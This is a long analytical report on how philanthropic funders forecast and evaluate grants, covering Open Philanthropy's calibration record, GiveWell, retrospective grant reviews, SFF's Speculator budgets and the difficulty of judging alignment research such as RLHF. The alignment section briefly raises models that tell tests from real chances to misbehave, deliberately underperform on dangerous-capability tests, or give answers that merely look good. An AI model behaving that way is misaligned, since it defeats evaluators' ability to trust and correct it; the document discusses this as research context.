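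Most of the real examples in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), a review of Open Philanthropy's forecasts, are also about milestones. Staff gave a 70% chance that one grantee would have employees in at least two more European countries by January 2018, and a 60% chance that another would hire analysts within three months. A few are closer to a public benefit, such as a forecast of a 20% chance that someone would test a Covid-19 vaccine by deliberately infecting volunteers.

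Milestones are popular because staff can check them. Luke Muehlhauser wrote in an internal document, quoted by Prieto, that the funder might never know whether its grant caused a success, but can at least see whether the predicted events happened. Distant benefits are also hard to describe precisely. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in old forecasts that covered ten years or more, and found that many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases would be available in 2000, which could mean a universal vaccine or just several vaccines that most people can get. A forecast that a grant will "make AI safer" would be at least as hard to score.

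Staff sometimes predict an opinion instead, such as a 75% chance that an expert they trust will call the grantee's work "very good" after two years. This resembles Wang and Pfeiffer's proposal to score forecasts against a substitute for the real outcome. Another example is an 80% chance that staff will want to renew a grant. This is a weaker test because the forecaster may also recommend the renewal.

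### Open Philanthropy's record

By 16 March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions, usually three to eight for each grant they wrote up. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as either true (382) or false (361).

| Forecast probability | Predictions scored | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
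| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The forecasts were well calibrated up to 90%, apart from some possible overconfidence between 70% and 80%. Of the eight predictions above 90%, only five came true. That is a small sample, but if each event had a 90% chance of happening, the chance that three or more would not happen was only about 4%.

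The average Brier score was 0.217, which is only a little better than 0.250. One can see why by splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

0.217 ≈ 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecasts and how often the events given each forecast happened. It was very small. Uncertainty is the score someone would get by forecasting the overall frequency, here about one half, for every event. Discrimination could have ranged from 0 to 0.25, so the staff achieved about 15% of the maximum.

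One reason is that 59% of the forecasts were between 30% and 70%, so they did little to separate likely events from unlikely ones. Muehlhauser's explanation is that people can become well calibrated by practising and recognising the limits of their knowledge, but need information about the particular case to discriminate well. Staff made most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. Prieto wasn't sure that spending longer would be worthwhile, since staff had many other duties.

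The staff look better at distinguishing predictions that came true from those that didn't on another measure. In randomly chosen pairs with one of each, the prediction that came true had the higher probability about 71% of the time, based on the ten bands in the table and counting ties as half. The equivalent figure for NIH's review scores and citations was 54%, though that covered only grants that had scored well.

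Even so, the 71% figure may be weak evidence that the staff could tell good grants from bad ones. Suppose an officer gives every grantee an 80% chance of hiring someone and a 20% chance of changing a policy, and these figures are about right. His forecasts will distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, but they will be identical for the best grant and the worst. A funder could test whether staff can tell grants apart by having them forecast the same outcome for every grant, such as how a particular expert will rate the work in two years.

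The scores may also be too favourable, because the people who made the predictions usually scored them too. They could choose easy events to predict or score ambiguous cases generously. About 45% of the predictions that were ready to score had no true-or-false result. Staff had not yet looked at 487 of these, mainly because they were waiting to decide whether to renew the grant. They had looked at another 115 but not assessed them, for example because the wording was vague or checking would have taken too long. The predictions without results might differ from the 743 that were scored in ways that nobody has measured.

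Surprisingly, long-range forecasts were about as accurate as short-range ones. Prieto suggests that staff may have avoided long-range questions that seemed especially hard. Only 13% of the predictions were about events four or more years away, so the result is not evidence that staff could have foreseen what would happen eight years after Hale's application.

The staff may also have had a reason to exaggerate. After weeks of investigating a grant, they probably wanted colleagues to approve it, and high probabilities would make approval more likely. But they would make many more forecasts, and Open Philanthropy gave them a chart of their own calibration, so a habit of exaggerating would eventually show up in the chart. Hale had no such record to protect when she wrote about water companies. The table shows little sign of exaggeration except in the highest bands.

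Prieto compares Open Philanthropy's score with those of two groups of outside forecasters. Untrained volunteers in a large forecasting tournament scored 0.21 in their first year, and users of the website Metaculus scored 0.150. But these forecasters answered different questions from Open Philanthropy's staff and could update their forecasts as news came in, while the staff made each forecast once.

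Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make these predictions, but it has apparently not published newer figures on their accuracy. On 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which had paid for outside work on forecasting, though it still makes some forecasting grants through other funds.

### Late results at GiveWell

GiveWell, a charity evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes, has also reviewed its forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that staff considered unlikely happened slightly more often than they expected, and events they considered likely happened slightly less often. For example, forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened. Staff were a little overconfident, and could have improved their forecasts by moving them towards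 50%.

GiveWell thought it had learned more from the forecasts it couldn't score than from those it could. In January 2022 it made a grant for dispensers that let people chlorinate their drinking water. Staff gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 their best estimate would be that the programme was at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. In April, they didn't have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that it and the organisations it works with are often too optimistic about timing.

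Delays can also make a forecasting record misleading. If a funder scores only the forecasts that have results, it will tend to leave out projects that are running late. If it instead counts every forecast that misses its deadline as false, the water grant would look like a failure only because its analysis was late. The funder would do better to make two forecasts, one about when the analysis will be ready and one about what it will find.

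GiveWell publishes forecasts on its grant pages, and in 2024 it began posting some on Metaculus, where anyone can make a competing prediction. If outsiders were consistently more accurate than its staff, GiveWell would have a reason to consult them before making grants. GiveWell has an advantage over funders of AI research because it can predict something close to a grant's benefit, such as how many people will be using chlorinated water.

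### How 23 early grants turned out

A funder can also learn from experience by looking back at its grants and judging how they went. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, did this as an outsider for 23 grants totaling $803,650. The Long-Term Future Fund had made them in November 2018 and April 2019, so the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere left out five more grants because of possible conflicts of interest.

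For each grantee, Nuño Sempere searched Google and two websites where people discuss AI safety and philanthropy, then compared what he found with what the fund seemed to have hoped for.

| Outcome | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
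| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, which received 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. If the six grants without enough information all went well, the total would rise to 17. Sempere first took a lack of public information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that people had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. A funder could resolve much of this uncertainty by asking its grantees.

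Sempere made two of his assessments public. One was of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about AI alignment. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the two years after it averaged 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. But he noted that its value probably depends on whether the videos lead anyone to become a researcher or a donor, or otherwise change society, and he couldn't measure that.

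The other was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told Sempere that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, when it became financially independent, and that it was running 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, but he still didn't know how much good the centre had done, and said the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier.

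"As expected" is also hard to interpret when the reviewer has to infer what people expected. Sempere found the reasoning behind some of the grants opaque, and by 2021 he already knew how they had turned out. Dated forecasts from 2018 and 2019 would have given him something firmer to compare with the results.

He noticed that grantees who had already done similar work tended to do significantly better. A funder could use this finding, but it is only suggestive because it comes from one judge's assessment of 23 grants. Acting on it would also favour people who can afford to work unpaid until they have something to show.

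Sempere shared the full assessments only with some of the fund's managers. He worried that a public verdict would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, especially if he was wrong. His concern makes sense, but keeping the assessments private prevents grantees and other outsiders from correcting his mistakes, as they could if a university published a false case study.

### Six judges and nine grants

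Sempere's first review depended on his own judgement. Later, in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), he asked six people to compare research projects and examined how far they agreed. He reasoned that the value of past projects should be easier to estimate than that of future ones, though still tricky.

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six people he trusted, all with some knowledge of AI safety, to compare nine grants. These ranged from $100,000 for AI Impacts, a small research group, to more than $1.1 million for AI safety research at UC Berkeley. He asked them to estimate how much better the world was because Open Philanthropy had made each grant, so a good project that would have found funding elsewhere could receive a low estimate.

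The judges first estimated the value of the grants using two methods. In one, they compared grants in pairs ("A is two to five times as valuable as B"), and software turned the answers into a scale. In the other, they sorted the grants into groups, compared each grant with a reference grant from its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano. Both methods produced ranges that each judge was supposed to be 90% sure of.

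In 19 of 45 cases, the ranges a judge gave for the same grant with the two methods did not overlap, as if he had first said 10 to 100 and then 500 to 1,000. A judge's estimate of a grant's value is hard to trust if it depends this much on how one asks. Some of the inconsistency probably came from the unfamiliar software, and one participant found the second method painful to fill in.

Each judge then looked at both sets of answers and gave a best guess. Many thought one grant accounted for most of the total value. One judge attributed 71% of the value to research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to his second choice, scholarships for two students. Most judges thought several grants were nearly worthless, and they disagreed about whether some had done harm.

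About a month later, most of the judges discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. Sempere describes the new estimates as mostly in agreement, but their ranges were wide. The judges shared out about 100 points, and for the Oxford grant the narrowest of the six ranges ran from 48 to 90. The widest, from 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with almost any other estimate. Another judge's range ran from −16 to 54, which allows for the possibility that the grant did harm. All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54.

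Discussion may have brought the judges' estimates closer by letting them share what they knew, since each knew some grants better than others. It may also have made them defer to the most confident speaker, as REF panellists sometimes seem to have done. They had all received a briefing beforehand with some of Sempere's opinions, which could have pulled their estimates in the same direction. Sempere took the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggested having a separate group judge the same grants.

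The whole exercise took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimated that reviewing every grant in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which these funders belong, would take between one person working half time and two working full time. The exercise took far less time per grant than the 30 days of staff time spent on a REF case study, but its judges collected far less evidence.

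For important decisions he recommended breaking a grant's effect into steps. He tried this for GovAI, the Oxford group, with some quick guesses. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) before 2030. If so, there was a 30% chance that it would happen in Britain, and then a 90% chance that DeepMind would be the builder. GovAI's work would raise the chance of this going well from 50% to 55%. Multiplied together, these give

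0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0016

or a 0.16 percentage point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Sempere reported 0.081 points, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. When he replaced the guesses with ranges, he got 0.52 points.

Spelling out the steps lets readers find such mistakes and argue with each number. The most important number is the five-point improvement, which Sempere based mainly on GovAI's founder having taken a senior job at DeepMind. That happened after the grant, but everything else in the calculation is a forecast. Four years after Open Philanthropy paid the grant, anyone judging its value still had to predict when and where someone would build a transformative technology.

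### Grantmakers who earn a bigger budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives some of its grantmakers a direct stake in being right. Its main grant round takes six to eight months, so to fund urgent projects sooner, it lets about 40 people called Speculators recommend grants from individual budgets, typically of $400,000. According to the fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, these budgets totaled about $20 million in February 2025, up from $4 million at the start. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the money.

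Reviewers in the main round later assess each of these early grants, and the fund adjusts the Speculator's budget accordingly. In the fund's own example, Alice starts with $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the Beta Institute, which leaves her with $150,000. The reviewers then compare the grant with the most valuable dollar in the round and decide that it was worth $33,000 on that scale. The fund multiplies this by a common factor, here three, and adds the result to what she had left:

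$150,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

With the same factor, her budget would shrink if the reviewers valued her grant at less than about $16,700. Tallinn sets the factor indirectly, by choosing the total to add back to all the budgets. If the reviewers valued every Speculator's grants half as highly, the factor would double and nobody's budget would be affected. Alice therefore gains by choosing better grants than the other Speculators do, however generous the reviewers are that year.

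The fund calls these claims on future budgets "impact futures". They resemble impact certificates, but nobody has to find outside investors, and Alice never receives any money. If she is also a reviewer, the software excludes her opinions when it values her grant. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* explains that another programme, Lightspeed Grants, used the same idea and raised or cut the budgets of people who made early grants.

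The later reviewers have usually seen very little of a project's results. Under the rules in *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, Speculators could approve grants for the main round until 6 May 2026, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September. A research group that received its first money in May would have finished very little by then. So the reviewers were mostly making a second forecast, with more time and more opinions. The Speculator's reward depended on predicting what those reviewers would think.

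This can still be useful if the reviewers' judgement is good but slow, because the system finds people who can anticipate it within a week or two. But it may discourage support for unpopular projects. Results can prove an unpopular researcher right, as in Gross and Bergstrom's 2021 model. The rules allow a Speculator to back projects that the reviewers are unlikely to value, but she will probably lose budget, and therefore future influence, before any results arrive.

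An early grant has also become almost a requirement for entering the main round. The 2026 rules guarantee a place only to applicants who have one, and in past rounds more than 95% of the applications that reviewers assessed had an early grant. Reviewers can add other applications, but rarely do. If every Speculator turns down a good project, the reviewers will probably never assess it, and no Speculator's budget will shrink. The fund could estimate how often this happens by sending its reviewers a random sample of the applications that Speculators rejected.

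Lightcone Commons, a newer platform from an organisation that helped build the fund's software, applies a similar idea to many funders at once. Funders can look at evaluators' past recommendations before deciding whose advice to follow, and evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders allocate to them. Evaluators can earn more by building a good record, but they can also earn more by being persuasive, unless the record includes what happened to the projects they recommended.

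## What alignment research can show, how soon, and what its funders ask

Dr Hale's hospitals could count infections before and after they started heating their pipes. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, has no comparable measure. Much of it aims to prevent a disaster involving systems more capable than today's. If the disaster never happens, nobody will know whether the research prevented it, and if it does happen, the evidence will come too late to help.

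Suppose a research programme, if it works, cuts the chance of such a disaster from 10% to 8%. A funder thinks it equally likely that the programme worked or that it made no difference. Years then pass without a disaster. By Bayes' rule:

P(worked | no disaster) = (0.5 × 0.92) / (0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.505

The funder's confidence that the programme worked has risen only from 50% to 50.5%, even though a cut of two percentage points would be an enormous achievement. Anyone who wants to judge alignment research by its results therefore has to look for earlier signs.

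### Signs that appear sooner

The Long-Term Future Fund told donors, in its description in the grants directory Granted AI, that organisations must rely on substitute measures of impact, such as whether their researchers are making progress on relevant questions. It added that there is "no robust way of knowing" whether success on these measures improves the long-term future, and advised donors who prefer strong feedback to consider global health instead.

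Replication is often the earliest sign. In an invented example, Dr Osei builds a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is lying. Another team can try the probe on other models within weeks. If it works there too, the original result probably wasn't a fluke.

But people can test the probe only on models that exist. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, warned that many techniques for early transformative systems "seem likely to break down" as AI advances, because they depend on the AI being unable to outsmart people. The failures that matter most may also be too rare to appear in tests. If a safety method has no failures in 1,000 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a product that handles 100 million conversations a day would have 300,000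 failures daily. If a second team ran another 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate would only fall by half.

Adoption by an AI company is a stronger sign, because a company with a real system to run has decided that the method is worth using. However, it may have adopted the method to make its product more popular or to look responsible. *Our grantmaking process*, from ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce AI risk, calls adopting a method to look responsible "safety-washing" and warns that it can make people complacent. Companies may also use a method privately, so a lack of known adopters doesn't prove that the research had no effect.

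Some of the potential adopters are also funders. *The Alignment Project* describes a grant programme run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, and lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the programme's backers. If one of them used Osei's probe after helping to pay for it, that would be weaker evidence of impact than adoption by a company with no connection to the project. But a company that helps choose projects can point researchers to problems it has.

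A method can also become part of safety evaluations or government rules. If every developer had to run Osei's probe before releasing a model, the probe would be applied to far more models than if one company used it. But evaluators need something they can measure today, and may settle for a weak test because it is the only one available. Open Philanthropy also raised the possibility in its call that future models could distinguish a test from a real opportunity to misbehave, or deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Wide use of a test that models can cheat on would do harm, because people would trust models that had passed it.

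A funder can be more confident when several of these signs agree, but not as confident as if the signs were independent. The people who replicate studies, adopt methods and write rules often share the same view of how AI could go wrong. If that view is mistaken, they may all agree that a piece of research was valuable when it wasn't.

### Human feedback as an impact case study

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the best-known product of alignment research. People pick the better answer from each pair a model produces. A separate program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

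If OpenAI were a British university, its case study might contain the following:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Research | A 2017 paper showed that AI systems could learn from human comparisons. By 2019 a team at OpenAI had applied the method to language models. |
| Route to use | The team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. |
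| Reach | ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. |
| Significance | Chatbots became better at following instructions and at avoiding offensive or harmful answers. |
| Sources | The published papers, the staff who built the product and outside estimates of its use. |

A REF panel would probably give this 4*. The same company did the research and sold the product, so the link between them is unusually clear. The panel might question whether the benefit would have happened anyway, since Christiano himself thinks somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. Even so, the research seems to easily qualify as a "distinct and material" contribution to ChatGPT.

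But Christiano wanted to make progress towards controlling much more capable systems, not to make a popular chatbot. People who share his aim still disagree about whether RLHF helped.

In a 2023 retrospective, he argued that it did. Researchers find it hard to work on difficult alignment problems before someone has built the basic solution, because they can only speculate about how it will fail. More ambitious methods also use the same ingredients. In debate, for example, AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a human judge, and developers train them on the judge's decisions. The work also taught researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

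Critics reply that RLHF made AI more useful and profitable, which brought in money and sped up progress towards dangerous systems. They also worry that it hides problems, since it trains models to give answers that look good to people, which may still be bad. Christiano responded to the second point that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study the problems it might hide. He added that companies would otherwise have covered up the same faults with cruder fixes.

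Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund who later started Lightcone Commons, pressed Christiano on the first point. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment, and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Part of the disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka was comparing the $10 billion with a total AI investment of $200–500 billion, and Christiano was happy to accept the resulting increase of 2–5%.

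They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward. Christiano guessed one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Christiano estimated the effect of his own work on RLHF and early language models at a few days. Habryka thought RLHF was responsible for at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which by his guess would be at least four to eight weeks.

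Suppose the early work on RLHF also advanced alignment research by three weeks, and that a week of extra alignment progress is worth a week of delay in AI. If the work sped up AI by a few days, as Christiano estimates, it produced a net gain of more than two weeks. By Habryka's estimate, it produced a net loss of one to five weeks. The three weeks are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real figure, but the example shows how two well-informed people could disagree about whether an outstanding case study describes a benefit or a harm.

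Later events didn't settle the matter. In early 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became notorious for hostile replies. Outsiders suspected Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behaviour as evidence that the method had been essential to ChatGPT's success. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, and they could point to earlier models without RLHF that didn't have the same faults.

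If other people would have developed RLHF a year later, the early work is responsible for one year of both its benefits and its harms. Calling the harms inevitable while claiming the benefits in full would be inconsistent. Christiano mostly avoids this by claiming only that having the method earlier was valuable because it let researchers start on the next problem.

The objection he found most compelling concerns that next problem. He had expected methods such as debate to show interesting results on fairly small language models, but they needed models about 100 times larger. Researchers could perhaps have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on something that already worked at a small scale. This is also a judgement about what would have happened otherwise, so a REF-style audit of the papers, the product and the number of users could not resolve it.

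### Research cycles and the pace of AI

RLHF took about five years to go from the 2017 paper to ChatGPT, which is quick by the standards of the REF. REF 2029 covers benefits over the eight years from August 2020, shortly after OpenAI first let outside developers use GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. A panel judging alignment research at the end of such a period will often be assessing methods designed for systems nobody uses any more.

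In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wrote that developers might several times that year release an AI system more capable than any before it, with the releases a few weeks or months apart. If a new leading model arrives every three months, a two-year grant will span eight of them, and an eight-year REF period 32. Open Philanthropy also wrote that AI agents could already do some open-ended tasks that take people a few hours, and that the range of tasks they could do as well as people was growing every few months. It wanted to prepare for the chance that AI could do most of the work of office professionals within a few years. A funder planning an assessment for 2034 can't sensibly assume that AI, or alignment research, will look much as it does now. If the most important decisions about advanced AI come before then, even an accurate assessment will be too late to influence them.

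Fast progress does help ex post assessment in one way, because some signs of impact appear sooner. A company can try a new monitoring method on its next model within months, whereas a new drug needs years of trials. But this applies only to research that a company can use right away.

Funders also change quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 and announced in August 2026 that it was closing. A researcher who began a project in 2018, expecting the fund to pay for a proven result eight years later, would have been seeking payment just as it shut down. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that its managers wanted to do other work and that other funders had moved into the field. They decided against passing on the name because the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. This is a problem for retroactive funding, because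 researchers must guess what those people, or their successors, will value years later.

Government money is not necessarily more predictable. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI said it expected to reopen the Alignment Project in summer 2026, but it later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

### What the application forms ask

Alignment funders all want to know how a project could reduce the risks from AI, but they differ in how much of the answer they expect from the applicant.

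Coefficient Giving, which ran the 2025 call under its old name, Open Philanthropy, answered much of the question itself by listing 21 research areas and explaining the two dangers that worried it most. One was that AI agents with roughly human abilities might develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals. The other was that today's safety techniques might fail on systems far more capable than people. Applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, and the funder said it might later ask them to "connect your proposal to these motivations".

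This gives applicants less reason to exaggerate than a blank box headed "impact". Osei could write that her probe would help people to monitor AI agents, and leave the funder to decide how much that matters. But an applicant who sees the danger differently has to argue against the funder's view. The funder accepted projects outside the call's list but gave them lower priority, and admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. Coefficient Giving's *Apply for funding* says that the organisation rarely funds unsolicited proposals outside its open programmes.

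Staff then investigate the promising applications. For a small grant, a research plan, a budget and a short video call could be enough. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a training placement with the team, says trainees help investigate grants and write assessments of how important, neglected and tractable possible projects are. So the written case for a grant, like the predictions that often go with it, comes largely from people who don't receive the money.

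The Long-Term Future Fund asked applicants more directly. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of philanthropic funds with a shared application process. Manifund's *private test 2024 may 15 1542* (2024), a test page, reproduces questions from an EA Funds form. They include "what is the path to impact?" and cover the project's goal, how the applicant would know whether they had achieved it, and previous successes and failures. The question about recognising success is the most useful for a later check, because the funder can return to the answer when the grant ends.

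Funders don't always evaluate grants afterwards. Tom Barnes, a manager of a sister fund that supports the effective altruism movement, said that it had no process for doing so. It asked grantees to fill in a short form about their impact after six months, and could compare their record with their original plans if they applied again. This gives some reason to be careful, but only to grantees who hope for a renewal. The fund also often contacted references before making a decision because, Barnes noted, claims in an application can be hard to verify without them. Among applicants' mistakes, he listed trying to maximise the chance of getting a grant instead of the project's impact, though if the tactic works, it is a mistake only from the funder's point of view.

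Some of the fund's former managers will continue at the ARM Fund, where they prefer applicants with a clear "theory of change", an account of how the work could make the arrival of advanced AI safer. They will still support a project with a vaguer case if it seems good enough. One grantmaker writes an assessment and scores the application from −5 to +5, and others can add their scores. The project is funded if its average score is above a threshold of about 2.5 to 3. Negative scores are for projects that a grantmaker thinks would do harm, for example by speeding up AI, whereas NSF's Broader Impacts questions cover only benefits.

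The closing fund's successor promises more public reporting. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes quarterly reports that will include an assessment of impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. The fund expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few great successes to justify the rest. If so, one quarter's grants will be weak evidence of its judgement. If one grant in 50 were a great success, a fund that made 20 grants in a quarter would have a 67% chance of having none among them, even if it had chosen well. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*, a page of advice for donors, says the organisation will probably evaluate the new fund in early 2027. By then Giving What We Can will be able to review how the fund makes decisions, but hardly any of the results.

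AISI's Alignment Project has the most formal process. It awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round, an average of roughly £450,000. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives applicants up to 500 words to explain the problem they want to solve and why it matters, and another 500 for what they will produce and when. One of the five criteria is whether the proposal is "actionable", for which applicants should "outline pathways for impact", including how they will share their findings or get people to apply them. The UK research councils asked for something similar until 2020.

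Shortlisted applicants then spend about four weeks improving their proposals with an expert called a research sponsor. A month of technical discussion would probably reveal a good deal about whether Osei understands her subject, and she couldn't get a language model to do it for her. But a panel independent of the sponsors assesses the final application. The panel didn't help design the project, so it can judge it without loyalty, though a strong sponsor may have made a weak idea presentable.

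Grantees normally get their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. At the end, AISI staff compare a final report with the agreed outcomes. Promising work and not doing it is therefore risky, because someone will check within weeks and can withhold the money. Overstating the pathway to impact doesn't carry the same risk. If Osei delivers the probe and publishes her results, she has met her milestones, whether or not any company ever uses the probe. Applicants therefore have a reason to promise modest deliverables and make ambitious claims about what will follow from them.

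AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, goes further and asks for research that would not happen without its money, according to AISI's *Grants*. This kind of attribution is difficult to establish even after the research is done, and few applicants will volunteer that they would have done the project anyway.

### Should researchers have to explain how their work will help?

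An explicit theory of impact breaks a distant hope into steps. Osei's might look like this:

1. By June 2027, the probe catches 90% of lies in three current models.
2. By December 2027, an outside team gets a similar result on a model that Osei has never used.
3. By 2029, an AI company uses the probe to monitor a model that the public can use.
4. The probe catches a dangerous deception that people would otherwise have missed.

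A funder could check the laboratory results and the replication within a two-year grant, and ask companies about adoption a little later. The dangerous deception may never happen. If Osei had written only that her research would make AI safer, the funder would have nothing to check.

Writing down the steps can also show that a project wouldn't have the intended impact. Christiano supports RLHF but doesn't think that improving it automatically counts as alignment work. He wants researchers to argue that a project helps prevent an important way AI systems could fail. Without that requirement, a researcher could describe almost any improvement to a chatbot as a contribution to safety, and the funder might accidentally pay to speed up AI.

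Another reason to ask for a written argument is that funders who don't will most likely rely on reputation and personal contacts instead. Alignment is a small field, and a reader of the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement pointed out that many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. A written argument gives an unknown applicant a chance to compete, though a smaller one if language models make every argument sound convincing.

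The case against begins with what honesty looks like on a form. Suppose Osei gives the four steps a 60%, 50%, 20% and 5% chance, each assuming that the previous ones have succeeded. The chance that all of them happen is

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.003

or 0.3%. The project could still be an excellent use of money if the deception is dangerous enough. But 0.3% looks feeble next to a rival's claim that his work will help to prevent a catastrophe, especially if the rival leaves out the numbers.

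*Grant applications and grand narratives* argues that application forms that encourage stories of enormous impact force people to choose between exaggerating and going unfunded. Someone who has learned to exaggerate on a form may find it easier to lie later. These forms also put off people with good but modest projects. Funders often respond by urging everyone to apply, which wastes the time of applicants who have no chance. Some people also enlarge a project beyond its best size to make it sound important enough. The essay suggests a form that leaves room for uncertainty and modest goals.

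This objection is mostly about how funders ask. They could state on the form that a 0.3% chance is acceptable and that nobody will be penalised for a small project. Exploratory research is a harder problem because the researcher may not know what the steps to impact are. Someone trying to work out what it would mean for a machine to have a goal can't say which company will use the answer in 2029. If a funder insists, she will have to invent something, as some academics admitted doing in UK grant applications, or switch to a project that is easier to explain. A funder that requires clear explanations will miss ideas that nobody can yet describe clearly, and those may be the ideas the field most needs.

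In its call, Open Philanthropy was already cautious about such work, setting a high bar for conceptual research on AI risk and for entirely new approaches to controlling systems far more capable than people, though it acknowledged that the current approaches might all be inadequate. This caution may be reasonable. Many vague proposals are vague because the idea is bad, and evaluators who can't tell which ones may do better to fund work they understand.

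Christiano's own history supports both sides. He planned to finish a version of RLHF for language models in the first half of 2018 and to build a prototype of a more advanced method by the end of that year. Both forecasts were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. A funder that held him strictly to his plan might have stopped paying in 2019, shortly before the work became useful to OpenAI. But his expectations were specific enough that he could later say where they were wrong and by how much. Theories of impact seem more useful for learning from past forecasts than for holding researchers to them.

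Much depends on whether the researcher or the funder can better judge how a piece of work might matter. Osei knows more about probes, while a grantmaker who has read hundreds of applications may know more about what AI companies need. In its closing announcement, the Long-Term Future Fund argued that full-time grantmakers spend too little time on technical work to form deep views of their own, which makes it hard for them to back promising ideas that others overlook. If that is right, a funder can't simply excuse researchers from explaining how their work might matter and write the explanation for them. But it could ask exploratory researchers easier questions, such as what they hope to understand in a year's time and what would persuade them to stop.

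### Comparing the designs

A funder could rely on forecasts alone, pay only after seeing results, or make an ordinary grant and check the outcome later. Nobody has run all three side by side on alignment research, so the ratings below are judgements based on how similar schemes have worked elsewhere. Speed means how soon researchers get money. Cost includes paperwork, checking and what investors charge for waiting and bearing risk.

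| Project | Design | Sincerity | Accuracy | Discrimination | Speed | Cost | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with checkable results | Forecast only | Low | Medium | Medium | Fast | Low | Medium |
| | Retroactive payment | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| | Grant plus later check | Medium | High | Medium | Fast | Medium | Medium |
| Tools and training programmes | Forecast only | Low | Medium | Medium | Fast | Low | Medium |
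| | Retroactive payment | Medium | Medium | Medium | Slow | High | High |
| | Grant plus later check | Medium | Medium | Medium | Fast | Medium | Medium |
| Long-range theory | Forecast only | Low | Low | Low | Fast | Low | Low |
| | Retroactive payment | Low | Low | Low | Very slow | Very high | Medium |
| | Grant plus later check | Medium | Low | Low | Fast | Medium | Low |

Retroactive payment does best on experiments. Another team can repeat Osei's test, so she gains little by misdescribing it, and the funder can tell a probe that works from one that doesn't. The wait is also short enough for someone else to finance. Suppose the experiment costs $50,000, takes six months and has a 20% chance of success. Investors who want a return of 20% a year would need a payment of

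$50,000 × 1.20^0.5 / 0.20 ≈ $274,000

for a success. The high rating for harm reflects the problem of reckless experiments that happen to go well.

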